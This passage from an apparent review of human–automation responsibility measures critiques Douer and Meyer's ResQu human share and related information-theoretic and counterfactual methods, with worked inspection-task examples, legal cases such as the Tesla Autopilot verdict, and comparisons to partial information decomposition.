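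The measure seems to capture part of how people judge responsibility. According to the review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Gerstenberg and Lagnado tested it on groups of people counting triangles. It predicted how participants assigned responsibility better than two simpler rules. One rule was based only on whether a player's answer had made the difference, and the other was based on how far off the answer was.

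Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame of a person acting under uncertainty as the expected degree of responsibility, given what the person knew. If ten marksmen shoot a prisoner and none of them knows which one rifle holds live bullets, the marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

They also calculate blame from what people know after the event. A farmer's insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 percent, and the neighbour catches one. There is a one-in-three chance that the spraying caused it, so the farmer's degree of blame is 1/3. If a cold costs $300, this suggests damages of $100. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the neighbour would get nothing, because the spraying probably did not cause the cold.

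Douer and Meyer considered the degree of responsibility unsuitable for intelligent systems because it is deterministic and applies to one known set of past actions, whereas a designer needs an average over uncertain future events. They added that people and machines are rarely complete substitutes or complements, because they depend on each other's work.

The objection about determinism is only partly fair, since the degree of blame allows for uncertainty. Looking back at one event is also what an inquiry has to do. A more serious difficulty is that an operator who makes the final decision could always have changed the outcome by choosing differently. The degree of responsibility is therefore 1 both for the person who presses the button whenever the bulb lights up and for an expert who studies a case and overrules the aid.

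### Two retrospective measures

Douer and Meyer later developed two measures for single events. The measures apply when the human chose the action. If the automation chose and carried out the action alone, as in automatic emergency braking, they set the human contribution to zero.

The informational share measures how much of the information behind the decision came from the human. It requires three estimates of how likely each state of the world was: one from the aid's output alone, one from the human's own evidence alone, and one that combines both by Bayes' rule. If D is the distance between two estimates, then:

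informational share = D(combined, aid alone) / [D(combined, aid alone) + D(combined, own evidence alone)]

The share is 0 if the combined estimate equals the aid's estimate, because the human's evidence then added nothing, and 1 if it equals the estimate from the human's evidence alone.

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. For distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q) / 2:

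D(P,Q) = √[½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)]

The expression under the root is a mutual information. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose between P and Q, then draws a result from the chosen distribution. The expression is the number of bits of information the result gives about how the coin landed. D is 0 if P and Q are identical, because the result then gives no information about the toss, and 1 if they have no possible results in common, because the toss can then be determined from the result.

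The other measure, which Douer and Meyer call reasonability, concerns the action. It compares the expected utility, U, of the chosen action with that of the best available action, using the combined estimate:

reasonableness = e^U(chosen) / e^U(best)

The best action scores 1, and any other action scores lower the further its expected utility falls below the best. The exponentials come from the softmax function, a standard model of choice in which people usually pick the better option but sometimes pick one nearly as good. Douer and Meyer used it so that a tiny advantage for one action would not make the alternative look unreasonable.

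### A reasonable decision that turned out wrong

In Douer and Meyer's example, an aid with a d' of 2 helps an operator with a d' of 1.5 to look for signals, which make up 20 percent of items. Correct decisions earn 10 points, a false alarm loses 10, and a miss loses 20. (One line of the paper prints the payoff for a miss as 20, which would make missing a signal better than catching it. The calculations use −20.)

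The aid reports a signal, but the operator's own reading is −1.5, on a scale where noise averages 0 and signals average 1.5. Such a reading is about 29 times as likely from noise as from a signal. The operator rejects the item, which turns out to be a signal.

| Evidence | Probability of a signal |
|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% |
| Aid's verdict alone | 72% |
| Operator's reading alone | 1% |
| Both combined | 8% |

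The calculation of the distance between the combined estimate and the aid's starts with the average of 8 and 72 percent, which is 40 percent. With this average, the two sums in the formula are 0.38 and 0.30 bits. Half their total is 0.34, and the square root of that gives a distance of 0.58. The same calculation gives a distance of 0.16 between the combined estimate and the operator's. The informational share is 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.16), or 79 percent when calculated with unrounded distances.

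The expected payoffs use the combined probability of 8 percent:

Accept: 0.08 × 10 + 0.92 × (−10) = −8.4

Reject: 0.08 × (−20) + 0.92 × 10 = 7.6

Rejecting was the better choice, so it scores 1, while accepting scores e^−16, or practically 0. Rejecting led to a loss, but an operator who always rejected on such evidence would be right 92 percent of the time. Judging the decision by what the operator knew beforehand avoids hindsight bias, which may have influenced the employees at the dairy.

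### Problems with the informational share

The 79 percent is calculated for an ideal reasoner with the operator's evidence. Douer and Meyer acknowledge this, and note that an observer usually sees only what people do, not the probabilities in their minds. The result would still be 79 percent if the operator had ignored the aid completely or had obeyed it without considering the reading, so this measure, unlike the human share, cannot distinguish between those two cases.

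It also depends on a reading that nobody else can check. If the other facts stay the same, the results for three possible readings are:

| Operator's reading | Signal probability from own evidence | Combined probability | Informational share | Score for rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 1% | 8% | 79% | 1 |
| 0 | 8% | 45% | 38% | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 44% | 89% | 30% | 0.00 |

A reading of 0 is typical of noise, but it is not strong enough evidence to justify overruling this aid. An operator facing dismissal would have an incentive to remember the evidence as stronger than it was.

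Greater skill raises the average human share but does not always raise the informational share. For an operator with a d' of 3, a reading of 1.5 falls halfway between noise and signal, so it provides no evidence either way and the share is 0. The less sensitive operator in the table has a share of 30 percent with the same reading.

The operator's share of responsibility also depends on the base rate of signals. Signals are uncommon in the example, which already favours the operator's conclusion. If half of all items were signals, the same alarm and reading would give the operator a share of 67 percent instead of 79.

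When neither the aid nor the operator's evidence changes the base rate, all three estimates are identical, so both distances are 0 and the share is 0/0, which is undefined. Douer and Meyer assign a share of one half whenever the aid's estimate and the operator's are the same, but the formula does not support that value here. The share is also unstable near this case. If the aid is useless and the operator's evidence raises the probability from 20 to 20.1 percent, the operator's share is 100 percent. Douer and Meyer advise reporting the distances along with the ratio, which would at least show how little information was involved.

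### Problems with the reasonableness score

The reasonableness score depends on the units of the payoffs. Dividing every payoff in the example by ten does not change which action is best at each probability, but it reduces the difference in expected payoff from 16 to 1.6 and raises the score for accepting from about 0 to 0.2.

| Combined probability of a signal | Score for accepting, original payoffs | Score for accepting, payoffs divided by ten |
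|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 1 |
| 39% | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 35% | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| 30% | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| 8% | 0.00 | 0.20 |

At the dairy, too, the score depends on the unit used for costs. For an operator who doubts the alert, checking the tank costs an average of 737 shekels more than flushing it, so checking scores 0. Entering the same costs in thousands of shekels raises the score to 0.48.

Douer and Meyer found that most actions score close to 0 or 1, which they attribute to the exponential function. The units matter just as much, as the right-hand column shows. An analyst could set the scale by fitting the softmax function to the choices of competent operators, and the score would then show how often such people make a given choice. Without such data, intermediate scores have no clear meaning.

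Douer and Meyer use the payoffs that the operator attaches to each outcome, so an operator who did not care about missing signals would score 1 for rejecting everything. A court would presumably insist on payoffs that include harm to other people.

### Comparative responsibility in court

Douer and Meyer hope that their measures can help courts apply comparative responsibility, which reduces an injured person's damages by that person's share of the fault. As Votruba (2020) explains in *Dividing Responsibility*, most American states adopted this doctrine in place of a rule that denied injured people any damages if their own negligence had contributed to the harm at all. Four states and the District of Columbia kept the older rule. Under the newer doctrine, someone who is 16 percent at fault recovers 84 percent of the damages. "Pure" versions let a person who is 63 percent at fault recover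 37 percent, while "modified" versions bar claims once the person's fault reaches or passes half.

Jurors usually set the percentages, and Votruba points out that the rules include no method for doing this. She asked 210 people online about a driver, Rick, who speeds through fog and hits a bus that has run out of fuel and is partly blocking the road. Among those who considered Rick negligent, his share of responsibility averaged 63 percent, with a standard deviation of 27 points and answers ranging from 0 to 100. Participants favoured multiples of ten. Real jurors deliberate and might agree more closely, but the spread helps explain why a formula is attractive.

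Guttel and Leshem (2014), in *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers’ Liability*, quote the Restatement's two criteria for dividing responsibility: the nature of each party's risky conduct, and how strongly that conduct is connected to the harm. An informational measure bears at most on the second, the causal connection, but in practice courts often compare how careful each party was.

In April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system through a Florida intersection at about 62 miles per hour, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The crash killed a 22-year-old woman, Naibel Benavides Leon, and severely injured her boyfriend. McGee admitted he was wrong to let his phone distract him (Fortune, 2025), and he settled separately with the victims. Tesla denied that its technology had played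 any part.

The jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Under the statute in Florida Senate's *Comparative fault* (2026), each party pays according to its percentage of fault. Tesla's part of the compensation was about $42 million. The other $200 million it owed was punitive damages, which were not a share of the victims' losses. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists Tesla's appeal as pending.

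Suppose McGee saw nothing of the road ahead. He then had no evidence of his own, so his informational share was 0, or undefined if the car's silence also gave him no information. Driving on might even be scored as reasonable given how little he knew, although his fault was that he didn't look. Chockler and Halpern's account of blame can avoid this problem by using what a person should have known instead of what the person knew. Their example is a doctor who prescribes a drug without checking the patient's blood pressure. For McGee, an analyst would use the evidence that an attentive driver would have had.

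Treating the average human share as a percentage of fault would also weaken a manufacturer's incentive to improve its product. In the weapon example, an upgrade cut the operator's share from just under 20 percent to about 2 percent. If the manufacturer had to pay the rest, the upgrade would raise its portion of the damages from each accident from about 80 to 98 percent. When courts compare how much care each party took, as Guttel and Leshem describe, taking more care reduces a party's portion.

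### What an inquiry could use

Some steps in Douer and Meyer's calculation would be more useful to a court than the final scores. In their example, an expert witness could explain that an alarm of this kind is right 72 percent of the time, and that rejecting the item makes sense only if the probability of a signal is below 40 percent. Neither figure depends on the units of the payoffs. To justify rejecting the item, the operator therefore needed evidence nearly four times as likely to appear with noise as with a signal. Jurors could then consider whether the operator had evidence that strong, perhaps by looking at the same image.

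Douer and Meyer suggest a similar analysis of the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its risk systems, and the chief executive and two heads of the equities team resigned. To judge whether ignoring the warning was reasonable, an analyst would need to know how often such warnings were false, how well employees could detect fraud without them, and what each kind of mistake would cost.

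Suppose one warning in 500 was genuine, investigating a warning cost $5,000, and an undetected fraud cost an average of $10 million. Ignoring a warning would cost $20,000 on average, so employees should have investigated. If the average fraud cost only $1 million, ignoring the warning would cost $2,000, and employees with no other evidence would have been right to ignore it. The analyst would have to use the losses that employees could have expected at the time, because using the $2 billion that the bank eventually lost would reintroduce hindsight.

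## Hard cases: shared evidence, random choice and unused vetoes

The ResQu model treats the uncertainty about an action that remains after accounting for the automation as the human's contribution. Someone who presses a button whenever a bulb lights up therefore scores zero, which is sensible. But an operator who makes every decision alone can score well below 100 percent, while one who tosses a coin scores exactly 100 percent.

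### Shared evidence

In the inspection task, 40 percent of items are defective, and the operator and the better aid both have a d' of 2.3 and a β of 1. Suppose someone turns this aid's screen to the wall, so the operator never sees its recommendations. The operator then makes every decision alone, so one would expect a human share of 100 percent.

The operator and the aid each reject 87.5 percent of defective items and 12.5 percent of intact ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, both reject 0.875 × 0.875, or 76.6 percent, of the defective items and 1.6 percent of the intact ones. The expected counts for 1,000 items are:

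| | Operator rejects | Operator passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid: "defect" | 316 | 109 | 425 |
| Aid: "fine" | 109 | 466 | 575 |
| Total | 425 | 575 | 1,000 |

The joint entropy is 1.737 bits, and H(X) and H(Y) are each 0.984 bits. The human share is therefore (1.737 − 0.984) / 0.984, or about 77 percent.

The missing 23 percent comes from a common cause. The condition of the item influences both the operator and the aid, so anyone who knows the aid's output can make a fair guess at the operator's choice. In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) reject mutual information as a general measure of causal strength because a third variable can make two others statistically dependent even if neither influences the other. A real example is the German screening study, in which radiologists who could not see the AI's tags still scored only 92 percent.

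A perfect operator, who rejects every defective item and no others, scores even lower. The uncertainty about this operator's choice equals the uncertainty about the item, 0.971 bits. The aid's verdict removes 0.440 bits and leaves 0.531, so the human share is 0.531 / 0.971, or about 55 percent. With an aid whose d' is 1, the verdict removes only 0.104 bits, and the share is about 89 percent. Replacing the weaker aid with the better one would lower the perfect operator's share of responsibility by 34 percentage points, although the operator would still reject exactly the same items.

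The effect of skill also depends on whether the operator can see the aid. With the better aid, the shares are:

| Operator's d' | Never sees the aid | Sees the aid and uses it rationally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (can only guess alone) | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 94% | 12% |
| 2.3 | 77% | 47% |
| Perfect | 55% | 55% |

The right-hand column rises with skill, as Douer and Meyer predict. The other column falls, because operators who get better at judging items also agree with the aid more often. The two columns are equal in the bottom row because a perfect operator has no use for the aid.

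### The limit in Proposition 2

The perfect operator is a counterexample to the half of Proposition 2 in which the human share approaches 1 as the ratio of the aid's sensitivity to the operator's approaches 0. If the aid's d' stays at 2.3 while the operator's grows without limit, the ratio approaches 0 but the share approaches 0.55.

In their proof, Douer and Meyer wrongly treat the choices of an operator who ignores the aid as independent of the aid's verdicts. The model assumes only that the operator's observations are unrelated to the aid's for items in the same condition. Across all items, the observations are related because both reflect whether the item is defective.

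The correct limit depends on which sensitivity changes. If the operator's stays fixed and the aid's falls to 0, the verdicts become worthless and the human share does approach 1. If the aid's stays fixed and the operator's grows, the share approaches the fraction of uncertainty about the item that the verdict leaves:

limit = H(S|Y) / H(S)

Here S is the item's true condition. An aid with a d' of 6 is wrong about once in 740 items, which limits the operator's share of responsibility to 1.5 percent. The share would stay close to zero even if the operator were a thousand times as sensitive as the aid.

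Douer and Meyer's numerical results could not have shown the problem, because they covered sensitivities only up to 3. In that range, an operator can be more than three times as sensitive as the aid only if the aid's d' is below 1, and such an aid provides so little information about the item that the share is high anyway. The other half of the proposition, that the share approaches 0 when the aid is far better than the operator, does not depend on the faulty step.

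The best defence of the measure is that it is meant to cover only part of what the operator does. Douer and Meyer call it the human's "unique" share, meaning what the human contributes beyond what the automation's output contains. A factory owner deciding whether to keep a human inspector might want to know this share. The hidden aid would make the same decision as the equally good operator on 78 percent of items, so the operator is partly replaceable.

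If we accept this defence, however, a low share can show that a human is replaceable without showing that the human had little influence. The rest of the responsibility can't go to the automation either, because an aid that nobody can see has no influence. For example, a doctor who diagnoses a tumour alone is just as much the cause of the diagnosis even if a computer in another building would have agreed.

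An analyst could leave the hidden aid out of the model, since no information flows from it to the operator, and the isolated operator's share would return to 100 percent. This would solve only part of the problem. If a perfect operator sees the aid's verdicts but doesn't need them, the aid belongs in the model and the operator's share is still 55 percent.

### Tossing a coin

Suppose the operator ignores both the item and the aid, and rejects whenever a coin lands heads. The choice is then independent of the aid's verdict. H(X|Y) and H(X) are both 1 bit, so the human share is 100 percent. With the payoffs of the inspection task, this operator would score −200 points per 1,000 items, compared with 700 for one who always follows the aid.

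Small amounts of randomness cause the same difficulty and are harder to spot. The rational operator with a d' of 1 overrules the better aid on 15.6 of every 1,000 items. Another operator might obey the aid except on 15.6 items that a lottery picks. Their shares are the same:

| | Rational operator | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Departures that correct the aid | 9.3 | 2.0 |
| Departures that introduce a mistake | 6.3 | 13.6 |
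| Score per 1,000 items | 707 | 672 |
| Human share | 12% | 12% |

The formula assigns all the leftover uncertainty to the human, so it cannot separate judgment from noise and counts a slip of the hand as much as a well-founded objection.

A high share is arguably the right result for the coin-tosser. Causal responsibility is not praise, and an operator who ignores a good aid and gambles instead has determined what happens to the items. Giving this person a low score would excuse recklessness. The students who overruled a better aid too often are a milder example, since their larger share came with worse decisions.

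That is fair as far as blame goes, but the result still depends on where the randomness comes from. If the operator tosses the coin, the share is 100 percent. If the aid generates random numbers and the operator follows its instructions, the share is 0, although chance decides what happens to every item in both cases. A high share therefore shows that the variation comes from the human's side of the system, but does not show that it comes from the human's judgment.

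### Shares that do not add up

Douer and Meyer write that their measure makes it possible "to divide causal responsibility between humans and machines". If so, the two shares should add up to 100 percent. They define only the human share, but swapping the roles of human and automation in the formula gives a share for the automation, H(Z|X) / H(Z).

In the inspection task, the operator's choice fully determines the action, so the automation's share of responsibility is 0. The rational operator's share is 12 percent, which leaves 88 percent assigned to neither the operator nor the automation.

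The total can also be too high. For example, a staircase lamp might have a switch at each end and be on only when the switches are in different positions, a rule logicians call "exclusive or". A person sets one switch and a timer independently sets the other, each up or down with equal probability. Knowing only the timer's setting gives no information about whether the lamp is on, so the person's share is 100 percent. The timer's share is also 100 percent by the same argument, which brings the total to 200 percent.

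At the other extreme, suppose a guard and a smoke detector each turn on the sprinklers whenever there is a fire, and neither ever makes a mistake. Knowing what either one did is enough to know whether the sprinklers came on, so each has a share of 0.

Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer (2010) introduced in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, explains this. It splits the information that two sources provide about a result into four parts: information unique to the first source, information unique to the second, redundant information available from either, and synergistic information available only from both together, as with the switches.

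If the human and the automation together determine the outcome, these parts add up to H(Z):

H(Z) = unique(human) + unique(automation) + redundant + synergistic

The human share does not isolate the first of these parts. As James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, explain, conditioning on one source does not simply subtract its influence. It removes the redundant information but adds the synergistic information:

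H(Z|Y) = unique(human) + synergistic

The automation's share likewise includes its own unique part and the synergistic part. Adding the two shares counts the synergistic part twice and the redundant part not at all:

sum of the shares = 1 + (synergistic − redundant) / H(Z)

For the four examples so far, the parts are as follows, in percent of H(Z).

| | Human share | Automation's share | Unique to human | Redundant | Synergistic |
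|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two switches | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Guard and smoke detector | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Rational operator, better aid | 12% | 0% | 12% | 88% | 0% |
| Coin-tosser | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Douer and Meyer's word "unique" is accurate when the operator makes the final decision, because the synergistic part is then zero, but it is wrong for designs like the two switches, where the human's whole share is synergistic. Even shares that add up to 100 percent can contain redundant and synergistic parts that cancel out, as in Williams and Beer's example of two sources that provide half a bit redundantly and half a bit synergistically.

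The values in the table follow from the entropies alone if no part can be negative. In most other cases the values depend on the definition of redundancy, and researchers have not agreed on one. For each possible result, Williams and Beer take the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources give about it, then average over the results.

Some of the disagreement cannot be resolved. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that no definition can have three basic properties at once: parts that are never negative, a chain rule for results with several variables, and invariance under relabeling of the data. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026) prove in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* that with three or more sources, such as an operator, a supervisor and an aid, two systems can have identical parts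 but different totals.

### Conditioning and intervening

Partial information decomposition explains the arithmetic but does not identify causes. For the perfect operator who cannot see the aid, it classes 45 percent of the information as redundant, although the aid has no influence on anything. Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, argues that a decomposition of causality has to be based on interventions. Data on how often events occur together do not alone show what would happen if someone changed one of them.

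A simple intervention in the inspection task is to reverse the aid's verdict before the operator sees it. This changes a rational operator's decision only if the item's reading falls between the two cutoffs, which happens for 92 percent of readings when the operator's d' is 1 and 36 percent when it is 2.3. All the operators in the table are paired with the better aid.

| Operator | Human share | Decisions that change if someone reverses the verdict |
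|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 0% | 100% |
| d' = 1, uses the aid rationally | 12% | 92% |
| d' = 2.3, uses the aid rationally | 47% | 36% |
| Perfect | 55% | 0% |
| d' = 2.3, never sees the aid | 77% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 100% | 0% |

In the top three rows, a low human share goes with a strong influence of the aid. In the bottom three, the aid has no influence, but the human share ranges from 55 to 100 percent.

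Janzing and colleagues use a more general intervention to measure how strongly one variable influences another. They imagine cutting the connection between the two and feeding the open end random values with the same frequencies as the real ones. The causal strength is how much this changes the joint distribution, in bits. They compare the intervention to handing out vaccines at random, regardless of who asked for one, while vaccinating as many people as before.

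Conditioning, by contrast, ignores the connection instead of cutting it. Janzing and colleagues prove that this underestimates the strength of a cause that depends on another cause. If one cause is nearly a perfect copy of the other, its mutual information with the effect, conditional on the other cause, is close to 0 even when its influence is strong.

A person who presses a button whenever a bulb lights up is a copy of this kind. If the bulb lights up in half of all rounds, the human share is 0. But the causal strength of the link from the person to the weapon is a full bit, because replacing the real presses with random ones would make the weapon fire at the wrong times. A piece of wire in the person's place would have the same causal strength. Both values are correct, because the human share measures what the person adds, while the causal strength measures what passes through the person.

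Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2020) make this distinction explicit in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*. Suppose train A is late and delays train B, which then delays train C. One measure of B's influence is how much sooner C would have arrived if B had been on time. Another is how much delay B added to the delay caused by A. They call the second quantity B's intrinsic contribution and argue that both are valid notions of influence.

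This is probably the strongest argument for the human share, which is 0 for an obedient operator because such an operator only passes on what the aid supplied. But the human share does not exactly match intrinsic contribution. A perfect inspector's choice exactly copies the item's condition, so the inspector inherits everything from that condition and the intrinsic contribution is also 0. The ResQu model assigns this inspector a share of 55 percent because it subtracts only what the inspector could have learned from the aid and credits the human with the rest of the information about the item.

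Shares measured by intervention may not add up either. In the two-switch example, cutting one connection gives a strength of 1 bit, and so does cutting both. In their later paper, Janzing and colleagues solve this by averaging each variable's contribution over every order in which the variables could be considered. The contributions then add up to the total uncertainty, and each switch gets half.

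It also matters which variables the analyst intervenes on. Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, set all the sources to independent random values. This breaks any link between the sources, so redundancy disappears and only unique and synergistic parts remain. Doing the same to the aid's verdict and the operator's choice would also break the link through which the aid influences the operator, so anyone with the final word would get 100 percent of the responsibility, including the person who obeys the bulb.

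### A veto that nobody needs

Suppose an aid checks batches of a medicine and approves 99 percent of them. A batch goes out if the aid approves it and the operator does not object. The operator tests every batch independently and would block any bad one, but the aid never makes a mistake. The aid's verdict therefore predicts every outcome, and the human share is 0, the same as if the operator tested nothing.

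The two operators have identical records, so any formula that uses only those records gives both the same result. Intervening on the operator's choice would not distinguish them either. Jansma measures the largest difference that setting a variable can make to the average outcome. Forcing the operator to block every batch instead of none would reduce the proportion that goes out from 99 percent to 0. By this measure, the operator has a causal power of 0.99, whether awake or asleep.

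Intervening on the aid distinguishes the vigilant operator from the sleeping one. If someone makes the aid approve a bad batch, only the vigilant operator blocks it. An employer could run this test by occasionally planting bad batches.

One defence of the zero is that a contribution should be something a person actually makes. Janzing and colleagues give the example of a driver who could steal the cash from a bank's money transporter. An economist explaining the bank's revenue would not count this ability as an influence unless thefts happened with significant probability. In their earlier paper, they likewise distinguish factual influence from potential influence, the strongest effect a cause could have. They prefer to measure factual influence, partly because the effects of rare events are hard to estimate from sparse data.

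This is reasonable for revenue, but less so for a safeguard, which exists to handle rare events. The same paper on intrinsic contributions includes an example that fits the veto better. Three authors write a document in turn, and the first makes an error. The second contributed only the second section but could have edited the first, so one may still blame that author for not correcting the error. Similarly, an operator who lets a bad batch through has added nothing to the aid's decision and may deserve blame for not overriding it.

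A record with no objections can also understate the human share, because the operator may still need the veto later. Suppose the operator has raised no objections in 1,000 batches. If the true rate were 3 objections per 1,000 batches, such a record would still occur about 5 percent of the time. The aid rejects only 10 batches in 1,000, so 3 more would be a large addition, and the true human share would be about 29 percent even though the measured share is 0.

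### Actions and their consequences

If the operator blocks one in every 10,000 batches that the aid has approved, the human share is 1.8 percent, whether the blocked batch would have poisoned a hundred people or was perfectly safe. The formula depends on how often each action occurs and how well the automation predicts it. It doesn't account for the harm or benefit that follows, because the outcome Z is only the action that the system carries out.

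A large share can be just as uninformative. If a worker randomly sends each item to one of two identical packing lines, the worker's share of that decision is 100 percent, even though nothing important depends on the choice.

Putting the harm in place of Z does not solve this, because harm also depends on the state of the world. For example, an operator in the inspection task who obeys every verdict of the better aid makes mistakes in 12.5 percent of cases, so the outcome (mistake or no mistake) has an entropy of 0.544 bits. After an alarm, 75 of 425 decisions are wrong, and after silence, 50 of 575, which leaves 0.531 bits of uncertainty once the verdict is known. The formula would therefore give this operator 0.531 / 0.544, or 98 percent, of the responsibility for mistakes, even though the operator's share of the actions is 0.

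The 98 percent comes from uncertainty about which items are defective. Neither the verdict nor the operator's choice determines this, and the formula assigns to the human any uncertainty that the automation doesn't explain. At the dairy, where every alert looks the same, it would assign 100 percent of the responsibility for ruined milk to an operator who always obeyed the alerts.

An analyst can measure what an operator contributes to the result by comparing the expected payoffs with and without the operator's judgment. For the rational operator with a share of 12 percent, the difference is only 7 points per 1,000 items. If the penalty for a missed defect were 200 points instead of 2, the comparison would reflect that increase, provided that the analyst recalculated the best policy for both the operator and the aid.

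## Other ways to measure the human contribution

The human share measures how much of a system's behaviour cannot be predicted from the automation alone. A hospital may care more about whether a mistake would have happened without the automation, and a university may care more about how much of an essay came from the student. Researchers have built measures for such questions, and some of these avoid faults of the human share but have others.

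### When an aid can change someone's mind

The ResQu model assumes stable conditions. For decisions in changing conditions, Saad and Meyer's *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* uses causation strength, which is how strongly one thing causes another. It first measures the automation's influence on the person and then derives the person's causal responsibility from that influence.

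In their test case, a repeated choice between two categories, the automation had a major influence only with certain combinations of human and automation sensitivity. The automation had to be highly sensitive to have much influence, but even very sensitive automation was unlikely to sway people who were themselves good at detecting signals.

The inspection task shows how this can be true even though, in the ResQu model, a good enough aid pushes any operator's share towards zero. An operator with a d' of 4 would be right about 98 percent of the time alone, and an aid with a d' of 6 is right 99.9 percent of the time. A rational operator using this aid has a human share of only about 1 percent, because the final choices almost always match the aid's output. But the aid changes the operator's mind about only 2 percent of items, since the two usually agree from the start. A measure based on changes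 of mind would not count this agreement as influence, so it should avoid the problem of shared evidence.

The ResQu formula can illustrate how steep the "responsibility cliff", the sharp drop in responsibility when a person gets tired, might be. In the inspection task with the better aid (d' = 2.3), a rational operator who grows tired would have these results:

| Operator's d' | Human share | Score per 1,000 items |
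|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 47% | 838 |
| 2 | 42% | 802 |
| 1.5 | 31% | 745 |
| 1 | 12% | 707 |
| 0.5 | Under 0.1% | 700 |

The figures are for an operator who notices the fatigue and relies more on the aid. An operator who didn't notice would probably keep overruling it, as the students did, and the loss would appear in the score instead of the share.

*Aided Decision Processes in Dynamic Events* suggests that the timing of advice matters too. In this 2025 experiment, participants made a series of connected decisions with the help of an aid. They largely followed the best decision rules, but relied on their own beliefs about the aid's accuracy, which were not always correct. They mostly made up their minds in the first stage, and using the aid typically slowed their decisions. An average over all the stages could therefore hide the stage when the aid had a real chance to influence them.

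Modeling changing conditions takes more data than calculating the human share. The analyst has to know how sensitive the person and the automation are at each point, and few workplaces measure how well operators see at the end of a shift. How the automation is presented also matters. Saad and Meyer later adapted a model of the human contribution to distinguish automation that advises from automation that decides under supervision, and the model's predictions generally matched what their participants did.

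### What would have happened otherwise

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) compares what happened with what would have happened under a different policy. It uses a structural causal model, a set of equations that calculate each variable from its causes and from background factors, such as the quality of a particular X-ray. An analyst can replace one equation, for example the rule for who makes the diagnosis, and recalculate the outcome with the same background factors.

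Their basic measure is the increase in the probability of a bad outcome:

blameworthiness = max{0, P(bad outcome | policy used) − P(bad outcome | reference policy)}

If the policy saves time or money, they multiply the result by a discount factor of at most 1. They do not say how large the discount should be.

This formula can separate operators whom the human share treats as equals. In the inspection task, let the bad outcome be a wrong decision and let the reference policy be to obey the better aid every time, which produces 125 errors per 1,000 items:

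| Operator | Human share | Errors per 1,000 items | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 0% | 125 | 0 |
| Rational, d' = 1 | 12% | 122 | 0 |
| Overrules the aid by lottery | 12% | 137 | 0.012 |
| Tosses a coin | 100% | 500 | 0.375 |

The formula does not count improvement, so the rational operator gets the same score as one who always obeys. The scores also depend heavily on the choice of reference policy. If the reference is an operator with a d' of 1 working alone, who would make about 309 errors, everyone in the table gets no blame except the operator who tosses a coin.

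For individual errors, Qi and colleagues consider a system in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a human. They sort each error by whether the human would have made it too, and assign responsibility accordingly. They tried this on a set of 5,863 chest X-rays labelled as showing pneumonia or not:

| Error | Responsible | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Human would have avoided it | AI and designers of the flagging rule | 73 |
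| Human would have made it too, but AI did not flag it | AI and designers of the flagging rule | 83 |
| Human made it after AI flagged the case | Human | 2 |

By these rules, the human is responsible for 2 of the 158 errors. But 85 of the errors would also have happened if the human had read every image, so only 73, or 46 percent, resulted from handing cases to the AI. Qi and colleagues concede that it may seem odd to hold the AI responsible for the 83 errors that flagging would not have prevented. They justify it with the standard that an AI should always consider whether asking for help could reduce the risk. This standard concerns the AI's duties, so the count combines causal responsibility with something closer to role responsibility.

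In this test, a stronger image-recognition model played the doctor and a weaker one played the AI, so the results illustrate the method rather than doctors' performance. Qi and colleagues also measured the overall effect with the F1 score, which combines the proportion of pneumonia diagnoses that are right with the proportion of pneumonia cases found. The score fell from 0.896 with the "doctor" alone to 0.831 with the combined system. They treat this drop as the system's blameworthiness, although their formula calls for a difference in error probabilities.

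Their other test has a larger problem. They replaced one of two human markers of school essays with GPT-4, a language model, and compared the new totals with the official ones. Agreement was 0.478 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, so they reported a blameworthiness of 1 − 0.478, or 0.522. But the official totals came from the human markers, so an all-human system would match them automatically. The 0.522 measures how much the new totals differed from the official ones, which may not have been right.

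The method avoids several faults of the human share. Switching off an aid that nobody can see changes no outcome, so the comparison gives that aid no responsibility. The analyst can also define the bad outcome as actual harm instead of an action. The unused veto remains a problem unless the analyst includes a rare failure of the aid in the model.

Qi and colleagues assign most errors jointly to the AI and the designers without dividing the responsibility between them, so their results are not shares of a whole either. They reject Shapley values, the kind of averaging that gives each of the two switches half, because this method tends to put the blame on whoever contributes most to the task.

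They leave sequences of decisions to future work. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) addresses that case, in which an early action can affect the final result by changing the situation or what others do next. Its method splits the total effect of one action among the later agents and the variables that describe the situation, giving each a score for its part. This could help with a chain of errors in which a person reacts to an AI that is reacting to an earlier human choice.

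### Taking away other people's options

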